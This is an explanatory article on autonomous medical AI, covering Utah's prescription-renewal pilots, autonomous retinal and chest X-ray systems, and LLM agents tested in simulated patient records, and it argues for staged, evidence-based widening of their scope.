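A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should always stop the software and bring in a doctor. The Legion terms come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the acne terms from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% would not meet either company's standard, though the tasks differ. Nolla's pilot, announced in October 2026, goes further than the others because it allows first prescriptions. Companies in these newer treatment pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full human review.

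Utah's doctors were not consulted before the first pilot began, and in April 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without being assessed may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce issued its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) the next day. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the office.

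### Images that no doctor reads, and agents in patient records

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No eye doctor has to check the image. In the company's pivotal trial, led by Michael Abràmoff, it detected more than mild disease in 87% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The system gives no result if the photograph is too poor. It may only be used for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease.

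Chest X-rays are harder because they can show many diseases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is approved in Europe to report some normal X-rays without a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues ran it on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients. It could have reported 120 of the 429 normal ones, or about 8% of the total workload, and would have wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The share is low because ChestLink leaves any doubtful X-ray to a person.

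Language-model agents have the widest potential scope, because an agent connected to a patient's record could read notes, order tests and write prescriptions. In *MedAgentBench* (2025), Yixing Jiang, Kameron Black and colleagues gave agents 300 tasks in a simulated record system. The best model completed about 70%, and did better at finding information than at carrying out orders. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is out of date. The difference between finding and acting may still matter, because a wrong order can harm a patient even if someone later corrects the record. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (August 2026) accepts supervised use of newer agents in selected tasks, but concludes that current evidence doesn't justify letting them prescribe independently. It notes that tests of these agents covered a limited range of structured,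 well-resourced settings, and recommends that pharmacists oversee them and that each hospital test them on site.

### For and against letting the software act

The case for autonomy is strongest where the alternative is no care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) cites an executive at the health system Intermountain Health as saying that up to 40% of today's providers may have retired by 2035. Waiting for a doctor can harm a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on a Friday evening.

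In the ACCESS trial of eye screening (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. A screening test that misses an eighth of cases can still find far more disease than referral if nearly everyone takes it.

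Software can also ask every patient about side effects, whereas doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. AI renewals should therefore be compared with how doctors actually handle renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made this comparison when it considered whether Doctronic's AI should need access to the patient's health record. But a doctor who has treated someone for ten years may know things that are not in the record and that the patient does not mention.

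One argument against automated prescription renewal is that a pilot can miss rare but serious errors. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. If they check 1,250 and find none, it could still be 0.24%, which would mean 240 serious errors a year at 100,000 renewals a year. The system's consistency makes this worse, because a faulty rule affects every similar patient, not just the patients of one doctor with a bad habit.

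Later checks may also be too infrequent. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes intermittent as these pilots advance. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Doctors who review a random 10% will find such an error about once every five months, after roughly ten have occurred. Patients' complaints and pharmacists' questions may reveal some sooner. Pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor, but they will probably check less closely as months pass without problems.

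Financial incentives may lead to more autonomy than the evidence supports. Holland & Knight point out that each additional use of autonomous software costs very little, so paying a fee per use could increase use without improving health. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep". TechTarget reports her concern that vendors may make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

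### When to widen a system's scope

A trial can put an upper limit on how often errors happen, but it can't rule them out. Whether a hospital can accept the remaining risk depends on how much harm each error can do. Utah's AI office applies this principle by requiring more evidence for uses where a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

The first is that something outside the model limits each action. A pump's maximum dose and a fixed drug list both do this, but the list has to be short enough to be a real limit. Doctronic's includes antihistamines, for which a mistaken renewal is rarely serious, and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. It would be safer to let antihistamines advance first and have doctors keep checking apixaban for much longer, even if both reach 250 prescriptions in the same month.

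Actions should also be reversible, or small enough that a person can respond before they add up. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, so pumps deliver it in small amounts and check glucose again within minutes. A 30-day prescription renewal gives a doctor an earlier chance to correct a mistake than a 90-day one. A cancer missed on an X-ray may go unnoticed for a year, so a system that reads images needs much stronger evidence before it works alone.

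Third, the system needs a source of information that doesn't share its faults. For a heparin pump, that could be a clotting test taken at a random time. For a renewal of spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, it should be a potassium result directly from the laboratory, because a patient who says "my last test was fine" may be remembering a test from two years ago. In the Utah reviews, missing laboratory results were one reason doctors wanted more information before renewing.

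Finally, the system should advance to each new stage only after good results in a trial that measures patients' health. Utah's stages are a sensible start, but they mostly measure agreement with doctors, who may be wrong or may have stopped looking carefully. The state could randomly assign people who request a renewal to the AI or to ordinary care, then compare missed doses, overdue blood tests and emergency visits. Full review should start again for each new drug group, model version or type of patient, because the earlier results don't cover it.
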